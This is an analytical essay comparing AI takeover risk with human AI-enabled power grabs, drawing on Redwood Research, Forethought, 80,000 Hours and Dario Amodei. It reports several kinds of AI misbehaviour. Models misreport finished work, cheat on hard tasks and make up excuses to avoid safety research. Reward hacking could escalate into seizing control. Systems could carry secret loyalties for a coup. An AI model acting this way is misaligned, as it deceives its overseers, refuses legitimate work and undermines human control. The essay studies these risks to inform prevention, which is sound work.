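Redwood Research, a lab in Berkeley, California, works mostly on reducing the risk of AI takeover. Two of its leading researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, nevertheless think that much of what could go wrong with the future has other causes. Shlegeris helped start the lab in 2021, and Greenblatt, now its chief scientist, joined around the end of that year. Christiano sat on the board in the early days, according to Redwood Research, and often advised the lab on research, so any agreement between his views and theirs is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

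Greenblatt and Shlegeris compared their views in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation of about four hours. They probably recorded it around the middle of 2025, since they had worked together for about three and a half years by then. Shlegeris took another five months to edit it, so it came out around the end of 2025 at the earliest.

### What the 50 per cent includes

Greenblatt put the probability of takeover by misaligned AI at 35 per cent. He gave "maybe 50%" for all catastrophic outcomes of AI development, including takeover, authoritarian rule and power grabs by people who do very bad things with the world. On these figures, takeover makes up 70 per cent of the risk, well above the 48 per cent that Christiano's figures imply.

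Takeover's true share is probably lower, because the two figures don't count the same events. The 35 per cent seems to cover every misaligned takeover, while the 50 per cent leaves out takeovers in which the AI is fairly reasonable and the result is basically fine. If 5 of the 35 points are of this kind, catastrophic takeovers make up only 30 of the 50 points, or 60 per cent, and other catastrophes make up 20 points instead of 15. Greenblatt also excluded from the 50 per cent concentrations of power that later dissolve or in which the people in charge behave reasonably. Adding all the tolerable cases back would also lower takeover's share, because the total would grow while takeover stayed at 35.

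The 50 per cent also omits a loss that Greenblatt considers enormous but doesn't class as a catastrophe. When Shlegeris asked how good the other half of possible futures would be, Greenblatt guessed that even a fairly favourable one would achieve only 10 to 20 per cent of its potential value.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Shlegeris said that many people he knows focus on AI takeover, but that it doesn't account for much of his uncertainty about how good the future will be. He considers several other problems about as large, or larger. A few people might gain power and use it badly. Even if power stays widely shared, people might make terrible choices and lose almost all the value the future could have had. Humanity might also mishandle its relations with distant civilisations.

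That last worry concerns acausal trade, in which civilisations that can never contact one another might still cooperate if each could work out how the others reason and acted on that knowledge. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think the universe is probably large enough to contain many such civilisations. Shlegeris worries about what happens if this trade goes wrong, while Greenblatt thinks it will probably be fine.

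A ranking of uncertainties in this sense can't be converted into shares of the risk. Someone who was certain of a takeover would assign it all of the risk but none of the uncertainty.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt both gave first place to uncertainty about how the people in control will decide what to do with the future. Greenblatt ranked AI takeover second and who those people will be third, with low confidence in the order of those two. Shlegeris ranked acausal coordination third and who will be in control fourth, which leaves takeover second or tied for first. Both therefore ranked takeover above who will be in control.

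Shlegeris still thought that some people dismiss the question of who holds power too easily. He described a kind of purity test among rationalists, the online community where much early discussion of AI risk took place. Some of them, he said, act as if anyone who really cares about the long-term future must worry mainly about AI takeover, and as if concern about bad people controlling AI were less serious. He admitted that this attitude had a reason behind it, because newcomers often assume that arguments about AI risk are about who controls the AI, and he agreed that they underrate takeover.

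Greenblatt thinks most people should work on takeover once they consider how easy each problem is to influence. Shlegeris said that Redwood puts more effort into takeover than into the other problems for the same reason. The lab has taken easy opportunities to help with the others, except perhaps with improving people's decisions about the future, which both men ranked first. Greenblatt added that many staff don't necessarily accept the more speculative arguments for working on anything besides takeover. He said other organisations could take up the neglected problems, but those organisations might never exist.

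### Takeover risk against the value of the future

Greenblatt's 10 to 20 per cent is his rating of a future in which humans stay in control permanently and remain basically sane, and countries about as democratic as present-day France control the vast majority of the resources of space. The bottom of his scale is a universe run by a "paperclipper", his term for an AI that pursues some arbitrary aim he sees no value in, and the top is what would happen if he thought very hard about everything and deferred to whichever body he considered most reasonable. He expects most of the value to be lost even if humans stay in control, because people won't reflect much on how to use the resources of space and because some disagreements would survive careful reflection.

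He offered this as a guess, and nobody can check it. Shlegeris had come to a similar view. As a child reading the forum LessWrong around 2010, he assumed that the future would be very good if AI didn't kill everyone, but later he thought more about what different countries would want once AI began to advance very fast. He expects them to get a lot of what they want unless a war disempowers some of them, and he dislikes much of it. For instance, he can imagine people on Earth keeping factory farms while others settle the stars.

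If a future without takeover is likely to achieve so little of its potential, improving it could be worth as much as preventing takeover. Greenblatt illustrated this by comparing two imaginary worlds:

- In the safer world, takeover has a probability of 5 per cent, and the future is worth 10 per cent of the maximum if it doesn't happen: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095.
- In the riskier world, takeover has a probability of 80 per cent, and the future is worth 50 per cent of the maximum if it doesn't happen: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

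The riskier world comes out slightly ahead, even though AI takes over in four cases out of five. Greenblatt didn't recommend acting on this. He thought it would be an awful trade and that the situation would look very different if everyone chose this way. He also thought such choices could be much less cooperative, presumably because people with very different ideas of a good future can all agree on avoiding takeover, but not on whose idea should justify the extra risk.

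Greenblatt took the same reasoning more seriously for small decisions. One project might lower takeover risk by 0.1 per cent while another made the future 5 per cent better if no takeover happened, and he thought the second could easily be worth more. If takeover has a probability of 35 per cent and the future is otherwise worth 10 per cent of the maximum, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001. Raising the value from 10 to 10.5 per cent adds 0.65 × 0.005 = 0.00325, about 32 times as much. But Greenblatt chose both effects for the sake of argument, and it is much harder to find a real project that would make the long-term future 5 per cent better.

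The comparison also depends on moral assumptions that many people would reject. It treats value as roughly proportional to the resources that people use well, so half of the maximum is five times as good as a tenth. If each additional gain mattered less than the one before, the result could reverse. If value were the square root of the score, for example, the safer world would get 0.95 × √0.1 ≈ 0.30 and the riskier one 0.20 × √0.5 ≈ 0.14.

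On a scale this large, the deaths of everyone now alive would barely change the total, and the sum gives no weight to the wrong of exposing people to an 80 per cent risk without their consent. It also assigns every takeover a value of zero, although Greenblatt thinks some outcomes would be worse than a paperclipper. If the average takeover scored −0.01, the riskier world would fall to 0.092 and the safer one to 0.0945, so the safer world would now rank higher.

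Beliefs about the value of a future without takeover may also explain part of the difference between moderates and people who think doom is nearly certain. Greenblatt had heard that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect humanity to achieve most of the available value if it avoids takeover, though he warned that this was second-hand. A hypothetical person might put the chance of takeover at 95 per cent and the value of a future without it at 90 per cent of the maximum. On those estimates, eliminating the risk of takeover would add 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86 of the maximum value, while making the future without takeover perfect would add only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

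If takeover has a 35 per cent chance and every other future is worth 15 per cent of the best possible one, eliminating takeover would add about 0.05 (0.35 × 0.15), while perfecting the other futures would add about 0.55 (0.65 × 0.85). Nobody could do either completely, but the second person has much more reason to look beyond takeover.

### Plans A to E

Greenblatt's probability of takeover depends heavily on how people respond to the danger. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, set out five possible responses that October, in order of how much political will they require:

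- Plan A: Strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work while AI advances slowly and under control.
- Plan B: The US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- Plan C: The leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands work over to AI systems, perhaps in a rather improvised way.
- Plan D: Institutions offer very little support. A small team inside a company uses limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover.
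- Plan E: Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. That range is wider than Christiano's 15 to 50 per cent, though Christiano's figures covered only takeover by systems that humans build.

Political will may not account for the whole 68-point difference. A world that could keep an international agreement for ten years would probably handle AI better in other ways too. It might also have agreed to slow down because the danger had become obvious, in which case the technical problem could be harder than average.

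Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, even though the difference in risk seems to favour campaigning for Plan A. He considered how likely each situation was as well as how dangerous. In an example with invented numbers, a campaign with one chance in a thousand of moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would lower the expected risk by 0.068 percentage points. If Plan D had a 40 per cent chance of happening, research that removed one point of risk under it would lower the expected risk by 0.4 points. A campaign with one chance in a hundred, however, would lower the risk by more than the research. Someone who thinks governments are easier to persuade could therefore accept Greenblatt's risk figures and still put governance work first.

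The plans are only about AI takeover, and a plan that reduces takeover risk could increase other risks. For example, Plan B would give one government a lead of up to three years over everyone else, which might make a power grab easier.

### Greenblatt's interview in August 2026

Greenblatt's estimate had changed little by August 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he put the probability of takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%". His earlier estimate of 35 per cent had no end date, so he may have become somewhat more pessimistic. Patel asked only about takeover, so the answer doesn't show whether takeover's share of the total risk has changed.

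Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median guess is that this would produce four or five years of progress, at the recent pace, in one year. People would then have little time to notice and correct problems.

The path to takeover that Greenblatt described in most detail begins with reward hacking, the cheating in training that Christiano also described. Penalising it teaches a system partly not to cheat and partly to cheat where people won't notice, and he doesn't know which effect will be stronger. As AI systems do more of the research and people understand less of it, more cheating could escape detection and training could reinforce it. Very capable systems that strongly seek high scores might eventually find that the most reliable way to get them is to take control from the people who could intervene.

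He had described milder versions of this behaviour in April, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often told him they had finished work when they hadn't, played down problems, and on very hard tasks quite commonly cheated without making this clear. He thinks the main cause is training that rewards work for looking good when it is hard to check, and doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging the work.

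This evidence comes mostly from his own use of the models on unusually difficult tasks, which make such behaviour more common. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that developers would greatly reduce these particular faults within a year, but he expected similar faults to persist in work that even experts find hard to judge, including much safety research.

Patel doubted that cheating would lead to takeover. He argued that children punished for stealing cookies usually grow into honest adults, not patient schemers, and that Anthropic's own tests had found less misaligned behaviour over time. Greenblatt replied that children have evolved social instincts and that AI systems go through far more training that might reward cheating. He also suspected that the models recognised most of the tests as tests. When Patel objected that this made good results look like bad news, Greenblatt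 agreed that better scores were evidence of improvement and said he would worry more if scores were getting worse. He had expected misbehaviour to become rarer but more serious, and thought this had roughly happened, although the 2026 incidents with AI agents were worse than he had expected.

Patel also asked why a system that only wanted a high score wouldn't hack into the company's servers, change the score and stop there. Greenblatt answered that companies would respond by protecting their servers and training against that trick, which could favour systems that pursue longer-term plans. If taking over became easy enough, a system might also do it simply to keep its options open.

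Patel's strongest objection was that smaller disasters would come first and force society to act. Greenblatt thought this was possible but feared that competition between the United States and China would keep development going, or that companies would fix visible symptoms and believe they had solved the problem. Patel ended the conversation more worried about reward hacking but still unconvinced that takeover was very likely. Greenblatt acknowledged that the arguments were complicated and that he might be wrong about much of this.

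Much of his worry was about governance. He could easily imagine a situation that was "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged". Ordinary fixes might be enough if companies spent the time and money on them and outsiders could check the results, but he thought companies disclosed too little for anyone to do that now. Even if companies succeeded in handing safety research to trustworthy AI systems, those systems might report that they couldn't solve the remaining problems in time and needed governments to slow AI development.

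### Whom AI should serve

The interview also covered a danger that would remain without a takeover. Patel expects people to depend on AI systems to understand the world, manage their property and use their votes well, and he wants a system that advocates for him as a lawyer would. He thought Anthropic's constitution, a public document that describes how its Claude models should behave, put the good of society ahead of the user's interests.

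On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said this slightly overstated the case, but he too would prefer AI systems that represent their users faithfully within certain limits. The constitution asks Claude to be good without settling what that means, and he didn't think a company could legitimately claim that much control over how people use its technology. He also worried about takeover, because a system with long-term goals for the world might seek power to achieve them, despite the constitution's rules against this. Misalignment would also be harder to recognise. He had heard of cases in which Claude made up excuses to avoid safety research that it seemed to dislike. This would be an obvious failure in a system built to serve its user, but developers might mistake it for a matter of conscience in a system with its own ethical views.

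However, a system that faithfully serves its user would also serve a would-be dictator. Governments today rely on human staff, who can refuse orders, delay them or alert the public. Greenblatt pointed out that a government staffed by obedient AI systems would lose this check, and that some abuses of power are legal. A design that makes takeover less likely could therefore make a power grab easier. He wasn't sure how to resolve this. He also didn't expect ethical rules inside the models to prevent power grabs, because the most powerful users would override the rules and only ordinary people would be restricted by them.

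## Why Forethought and 80,000 Hours rank human power grabs close to AI takeover

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might cope with very advanced AI, has done much of the work on the problem Greenblatt raised, that obedient AI systems would also obey a would-be dictator. Two of its researchers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, wrote *AI-enabled coups* with Lukas Finnveden in April 2025. Around September 2025, Hadshar covered the wider danger in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a problem to work on in their careers. The guide puts power concentration in 80,000 Hours' highest-priority group, though AI takeover is still the top-rated problem. Because Hadshar worked on both publications, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements.

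80,000 Hours ranks problems by how large they are, how few people already work on them and how solvable they seem, rather than by probability. Asked in an 80,000 Hours interview to compare power concentration with human extinction, Hadshar said power concentration could be a hundredth as important and still be a competitive priority, because so few people work on it. Despite rating the problem highly, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly, since nobody knows yet what helps and a bad plan could backfire.

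The argument that human power grabs are a large problem relies partly on the argument for AI takeover. If AI systems could overpower a government for their own ends, they could probably also do it for whoever controlled them. The two arguments therefore differ mainly in whom the systems obey, and someone who doubts that AI will ever be so capable can dismiss both. 80,000 Hours adds that extreme concentration of power would leave almost everyone without a political voice, and that it would tend to reinforce itself because the people in charge could use their AI to stay in power.

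### How AI replaces the people a coup needs

Very large undertakings now need many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and workers can strike. Hadshar described labour as something valuable that nobody can take from a person, although a government can lock the person up.

AI could remove this protection in stages. If it did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, human labour would lose much of its value and income would go mainly to the owners of capital. Those owners could also turn money into labour much faster than anyone can today. A billionaire now has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the work, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. The owner of an AI workforce could expand it by buying more computing power, and could use it for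 projects that most people would find abhorrent.

Access to this labour would be uneven. AI companies already use some models they haven't released to the public. The first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead if each generation of systems quickly built a better one. That company's executives might replace employees with AI and, for good security reasons, limit the most dangerous capabilities to a few people. A small group could then command the equivalent of millions of workers, with no one in a position to refuse.

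80,000 Hours acknowledges that power might stay dispersed by default. AI progress could reach a ceiling, or automated research might not speed it up enough for one developer to keep a large lead. Competition could give ordinary customers systems nearly as good as the best. People who have power now, including voters and the press, would fight to keep it if they could tell what was happening. Fear of misalignment might also deter people from attempting a power grab, because the AI could turn on them.

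Hadshar thinks slower progress would rule out only some of the danger. A company would need an enormous lead over everyone else to secretly build a robot army, but a head of state could make the army's AI systems personally loyal to him even if he bought them from several closely matched companies. Hadshar said she would expect institutions to keep up if the world carried on at its present speed, but she doesn't find it plausible that it will.

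### Taking control of a state by force

In *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, a July 2025 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, Davidson discussed coups in terms of singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access. With a singular loyalty, an army's AI systems openly obey one official instead of the law, so he can cancel an election and have them enforce the decision.

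A secret loyalty is harder to notice. In a scenario Hadshar described, a chief executive instructs his company's AI systems to build one into their successors, which do the same to theirs, and the company becomes the government's main supplier. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but only basic ones that are easy to detect. More sophisticated hidden objectives might escape detection if the company gave auditors too little access, or if only its own AI were capable enough to inspect its products.

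Exclusive access means that a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else. They might design weapons in secret or hack into another country's military systems. In the most speculative version, which 80,000 Hours calls overwhelming cognitive advantage, they out-plan and out-persuade everyone else until others give way.

Hadshar's interviewer doubted that any of this would happen quickly, because armies are slow to buy new technology and existing suppliers resist change. Hadshar said the slowness made her more worried, because an army that avoids AI for years doesn't learn how to vet it and might then adopt it in a rush when a rival does.

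A coup also doesn't require an entire automated army. 80,000 Hours mentions that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can succeed by convincing everyone else that they have already won, and AI could help them control what people hear. These are weak precedents for the United States or Germany, since coups in mature democracies almost never happen. The argument is that such countries have been safe partly because a coup there needs so many willing people, and that AI would reduce the number needed.

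### Wealth and control of information

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. One route resembles the resource curse, the tendency of states funded by oil or diamonds to neglect their citizens. A government funded by taxes on workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, that reason would disappear, and the government might cater to the companies instead.

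Norway is an obvious counterexample. It is a rich oil state that has remained democratic, perhaps because its institutions were already strong, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. But Hadshar also pointed out that Norway depends less on oil than many other oil states. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. She expects AI eventually to supply practically all revenue everywhere, so she isn't confident that Norway's experience would apply.

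The interviewer found it hard to believe that voters would surrender rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote either. She imagines elections in which biased AI systems, run by technology companies, help parties select candidates, who then compete to offer the best handouts. Meanwhile, in this scenario, a small group decides foreign policy and investment in the background. She expects governments to redistribute some of the new wealth, but she thinks people who live on handouts depend on the state's good intentions because, unlike workers, they have no labour to withhold.

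A country or company might also outgrow the rest of the world. A country that started with half of world output and grew by 50 per cent a year, while everyone else grew by 5 per cent, would have 99 per cent of it after 13 years. According to 80,000 Hours, it would have to keep its technology from spreading and accept the loss of trade, which makes the scenario less likely. Whoever leads in AI might also claim the resources of space first and be able to defend them indefinitely, though it isn't clear that being first would bring such an advantage.

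Nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose from extreme concentration of power and so would have reason to stop it. Hadshar mainly worries that they won't understand what is happening. Change might be too fast to follow, companies and governments might work in secret, and people might rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours illustrates how this could happen without anyone seizing power. In its example, an invented company called Apex AI holds three of nine seats on a council that directs American AI development. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, but the proposal is dropped after the council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, predict economic collapse and citizens' own AI advisers argue that the merger serves the nation.

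People have made similar predictions about earlier information technologies. The interviewer cited research finding that most people still get their news from trusted outlets and are harder to fool than commentators suppose. Hadshar conceded that it might all turn out fine, but she expects the volume of information to force even judges and journalists to use AI to filter it. Elites also don't reliably defend their own interests. She observed that they are divided about existential risk, even though it is bad for them too. The winners might also have enough money to buy off potential opponents.

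Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how much the slower routes matter. Both take every route seriously, but Davidson considers deliberate power grabs more central. Hadshar suspects that a grab would often come at the end of a long and messy process, by which time the institutions we now think of protecting might no longer be the ones that matter. She would put more effort into helping people understand what is going on, which would help against every route.

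### The probability of a coup

According to the transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next thirty years at "10% or something". He would have said around 2 per cent based on existing political trends alone, without AI. He gave the higher figure because of fast progress in AI, the lack of interest in regulating AI companies and the weakness of current limits on the president.

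He gave no figure for the next five years. He said the only risk he saw in that period came from the possibility that AI starts to automate AI research. A few people might control superintelligence a year after research became automated, and a coup might follow a year later.

The 10 per cent isn't directly comparable with Christiano's 22 per cent for AI takeover or Greenblatt's 35. It covers only the United States, so coups elsewhere would add to it, but a US coup would not by itself give anyone control of the future. 80,000 Hours stresses that no single institution now makes all the important decisions, although a power grab in the country leading in AI might lead to world dominance.

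If half of the American coups ended that way, they would add 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, less than a quarter of Christiano's figure for AI takeover. Human power grabs would then deserve similar concern only if their outcome was more than four times as bad, if power grabs in other countries and by slower routes added a great deal of risk, or if the problem was easier to address.

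### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. Forethought published the piece, which is labelled a rough research note, in January and updated it in May.

Davidson first compares an average human with an average AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still rewards some selfishness because nobody can watch a person all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI system much more closely and use a great deal of training to reward kindness and honesty. Davidson found the models of early 2025 nicer and more patient than most people. He therefore expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, though he doesn't rule out that they will seek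 power.

But the average person's values are the wrong comparison, because the average person doesn't try to conquer the world. When someone seizes power, we learn something about their values, and how much we learn depends on how widely values vary. We know a fair amount about the values of people, most of whom want friendship, pleasure and games, but much less about the values of future AI, which might be excellent or completely alien.

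Suppose we score values from 0 to 100:

- An AI system has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 90 and a 20 per cent chance of scoring 0, so the average is 72.
- A person has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 60 and a 20 per cent chance of scoring 30, so the average is 54.

If only the worse kind of AI and the worse kind of human ever seize power, we should expect an outcome worth 0 under an AI ruler and 30 under a human one, even though the average AI is better than the average human.

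Davidson thinks this overstates the problem with AI, because whether an AI system seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it accepts correction and respects laws and property. Training might fail to make it accept correction and still give it decent goals. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the system didn't accept correction, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

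He suspects the evidence is stronger for humans. People willing to seize power for themselves are more likely to have the dark-triad traits of narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. In the example, if AI systems with bad values were twice as likely to take over as those with good values, the expected score of an AI ruler would be 60. If people with bad values were ten times as likely to take over as people with good values, the expected score of a human ruler would be 39. The conclusion depends on those two ratios, which nobody has measured.

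Davidson gives two further reasons to fear a human takeover more than an AI one. Humans can be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to torture anyone for pleasure. An AI able to take over would also be extremely competent and would probably avoid disastrous mistakes, for instance in dealing with threats from rivals. A human could do as well by taking AI advice, but might not listen. On the podcast, Davidson agreed that a dictator who demanded complete loyalty might get AI systems that repeated his latest opinion.

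He also mentions, in the human's favour, that many ruthless people behave badly because it helps them get ahead, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to. 80,000 Hours suggests that a regime with nothing to fear would have less use for censorship and torture, and that everyone might be materially rich, but it doesn't find such points particularly compelling. It puts some weight on the intuition that it is wrong to hand the future to a few people.

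The weakest part of Davidson's argument is probably the evidence from current models. He warned that future systems would spend much more of their training on automated tasks such as coding, which reward productivity rather than kindness, and might end up with goals of little value to people. In 2026 Greenblatt found that models played down problems and cheated on hard tasks, which suggests that the warning was justified. Cheating on tasks is very different from cruelty, but it makes a system's good behavior in conversation a less reliable guide to what it would do if it controlled the world.

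Davidson also doubts that AI would have alien goals, because AI systems and people seem to share the same broad concepts. But an AI system can understand a concept without caring about it. To answer this objection, he would have to argue that developers will try hard to make systems care and will largely succeed, but that success is harder to believe in the case of a system that has just taken over the world.

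If an AI takeover destroyed everything of value, a human takeover could be worse only if it produced something worse than an empty universe. Davidson's argument therefore requires either that there is a real chance of this or that AI rulers would preserve a good deal of value. He believes both, but people who think doom is nearly certain would reject the second, which helps explain why they care less about who controls AI.

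The comparison also depends on the number of rulers. Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be bad but much better than rule by one, because ten people would bring several moral views and have to compromise, and because a group is slightly less likely to consist of psychopaths. Above all, he wants a ruler to be open to other people's ideas of a good society, since nobody knows which is right.

AI takeover is not clearly more permanent than a human power grab either. Earlier dictatorships fell to rivals or revolts, or ended when the dictator died. 80,000 Hours points out that a single world power would have no rivals, an automated economy would make strikes useless, and AI systems could preserve a dead ruler's wishes. Hadshar is generally sceptical that anything will last forever, including an AI takeover. Human extinction is irreversible, but an AI that left people alive might later change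 how it treats them.

### Whether human and AI takeover are separate risks

Some researchers think the distinction between human and AI takeover is hardly worth making. They study gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, government and culture. Hadshar said they had called it a "random, arbitrary line" and that she more or less agreed. Much the same forces could leave a few humans, many AI systems or a mix of the two in charge. She keeps the distinction because a smaller topic is easier to analyse.

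She also sees the difference between deliberate and unplanned loss of power as more a matter of emphasis, and would pay attention to both. If pressed, she would worry more about worlds in which powerful people are trying to take control, and she thinks we will probably end up in one.

A comment under the online post about *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes an AI takeover much easier, because they have to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to keep it in check. Preventing coups would therefore also lower the risk of AI takeover, an effect that forecasters will miss if they treat the two risks as independent. However, if the AI did hand power to the plotter as instructed, that would be evidence that alignment was working.

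The distinction between AI takeover and human power grabs still matters when deciding what to fix, because alignment doesn't stop an operator who wants to rule the world. In 2026 some writers concluded from this that concentration of power is a bigger problem than alignment. They argued that takeover requires AI to go wrong in a particular way, while concentration could result from ordinary business decisions by well-meaning people. Successful alignment might even make concentration worse, a trade-off that troubled Greenblatt.

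The point about alignment is sound, and it fits the guide's point that fear of misalignment might deter plotters, but it doesn't show that concentration is the larger risk. Extreme concentration is also hard to reach, because AI has to displace most labour, rivals have to fall behind and governments have to fail to respond. The claim that it would happen through ordinary business seems plausible largely because milder outcomes could happen that way. Ten companies owning most of the economy is far more likely than a handful of people deciding everything, but it is also far less bad. If the United States and China each ended up with a narrow ruling group, neither would necessarily control the world.

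### Could concentration help, and could warnings do harm?

Concentrated power might reduce some of the other risks. A sole AI developer would have no competitors to race against, so it would be less tempted to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, great-power war would be impossible. And if only one group had access to dangerous AI, terrorists couldn't use it to make a bioweapon.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better safeguards could also reduce these risks without a benevolent dictator. The transition to a world with a single power could itself be very dangerous, because everyone who expected to lose would have reason to gamble. The guide leaves open whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks overall. This is a significant gap, because someone who thinks most of the danger comes from companies racing each other could accept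 the rest of the argument and still favour a single project.

Measures against one power grab can also make another easier. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but gives officials more control over its AI. Hadshar described the reverse case, in which a well-meaning company secretly builds in a way to switch off its systems if a government tries to use them to seize power. An audit that removed every hidden loyalty would remove this check too. Asked whether it would be better to trust companies or the government if forced to choose, Hadshar said there was no robust answer.

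Finally, writing about coups may give people ideas. Powerful people who hear that others could use AI to seize control might try to do it first, and those who hope to benefit might organise against safeguards. 80,000 Hours recommends work that plotters would find hard to use, such as transparency rules, over detailed accounts of how a coup could succeed. Hadshar thinks the danger depends on the reader. She doubts she could teach the head of an AI company a technical trick, but thinks she might notice something that the ruler of a country with little AI had missed. She also worries that heated language would make the subject partisan and a broad coalition impossible. She first wrote her guide about AI-enabled coups, then changed it to "extreme power concentration", partly because that title was more boring and partly because she had become more concerned about slower routes to power.

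## Dario Amodei's 2026 essay and the weight given to catastrophic misuse

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also worries more about people seizing power with AI than about terrorists using it. He nevertheless makes a detailed case for taking terrorism seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words that he published on his own website in January 2026. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appear in a new country around 2027. The national security adviser of another state would, he thinks, worry about five things:

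- Autonomy: the geniuses might have hostile aims of their own and be able to dominate the world.
- Misuse for destruction: they might follow instructions, so that terrorists could use some of them to cause far more harm than before.
- Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a rogue company might control them and use them to dominate everyone else.
- Economic disruption: they might work peacefully but so effectively that they cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
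- Indirect effects: the world might change so fast that some of the changes destabilise it.

The essay's first three headings correspond to AI takeover, catastrophic misuse and power grabs. Structural failure has no heading, though parts of it appear under the essay's last two. Amodei's examples of indirect effects include people becoming addicted to AI companions or letting AI direct their whole lives, which could happen through ordinary business without anyone being forced.

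Amodei directly compares the categories only once, saying we should probably worry "substantially more" about the seizure of power than about destruction by small groups. He explains in a footnote why he fears different people in each case. Someone seizing power has to overcome everyone else, so the most powerful actors are the most dangerous. Destruction requires only that attack is much easier than defence, so the danger comes from the large number of people who might try. He doesn't say where AI takeover ranks.

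Amodei gives no probability of catastrophe either, so he can't be placed within the moderates' range of estimates, but his position resembles theirs. He calls misalignment a real risk with a "measurable probability" and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively.

Amodei explicitly rejects the view that doom is nearly certain. One argument for that view is that gaining power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system trained on many tasks will learn to seek power in general. Amodei replies that this assumes a system that consistently pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. This could still lead to disaster in many ways. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction or take a moral idea to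 a murderous extreme. He also thinks theory has a poor record of predicting how AI systems behave, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of either safety or doom.

### Amodei's position as the head of an AI company

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects but had major problems, and reading it made him slightly more favourable to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz was more sarcastic, describing the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

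Some of Amodei's remedies would help his own company. For example, he wants the United States and its allies to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese government. Other remedies would cost Anthropic money, such as the filters that block help with biological weapons, which account for close to 5 per cent of the computing cost of running some of its models. He also wants laws that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. In January he called even a substantial slowdown of AI untenable, though in September he urged the industry to pace its progress.

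The conflict of interest matters most when Amodei lists who might seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that lead in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, which he admits is awkward for a chief executive to write. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, by contrast, considered leaders inside AI projects the greatest source of danger from hidden loyalties. Amodei's argument about terrorism is easier to judge independently, because other researchers have tested parts of it.

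### People with the motive but not the skill

Amodei thinks few people have had both the motive and the ability to commit mass murder, because someone skilled enough to release a plague has probably spent years in education and has a promising career to lose. Someone who wants to kill at random is more likely to lack the skill and discipline. AI could remove this protection by guiding an unskilled person through a long process and helping whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps people fix computers.

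Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that one adult in a million would kill on a huge scale if it were easy, and that one in 10,000 has the skill. Out of five billion adults, 5,000 would have the motive. If motive and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.5, and it would be lower if skilled people were less inclined to kill. If AI gave the skill to 1 per cent of the 5,000, there would be 50 people with both, a hundredfold increase without anyone becoming more violent.

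Past attacks fit this account fairly well. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Amodei, it also tried and failed to produce biological weapons, even though one member had training in virology.

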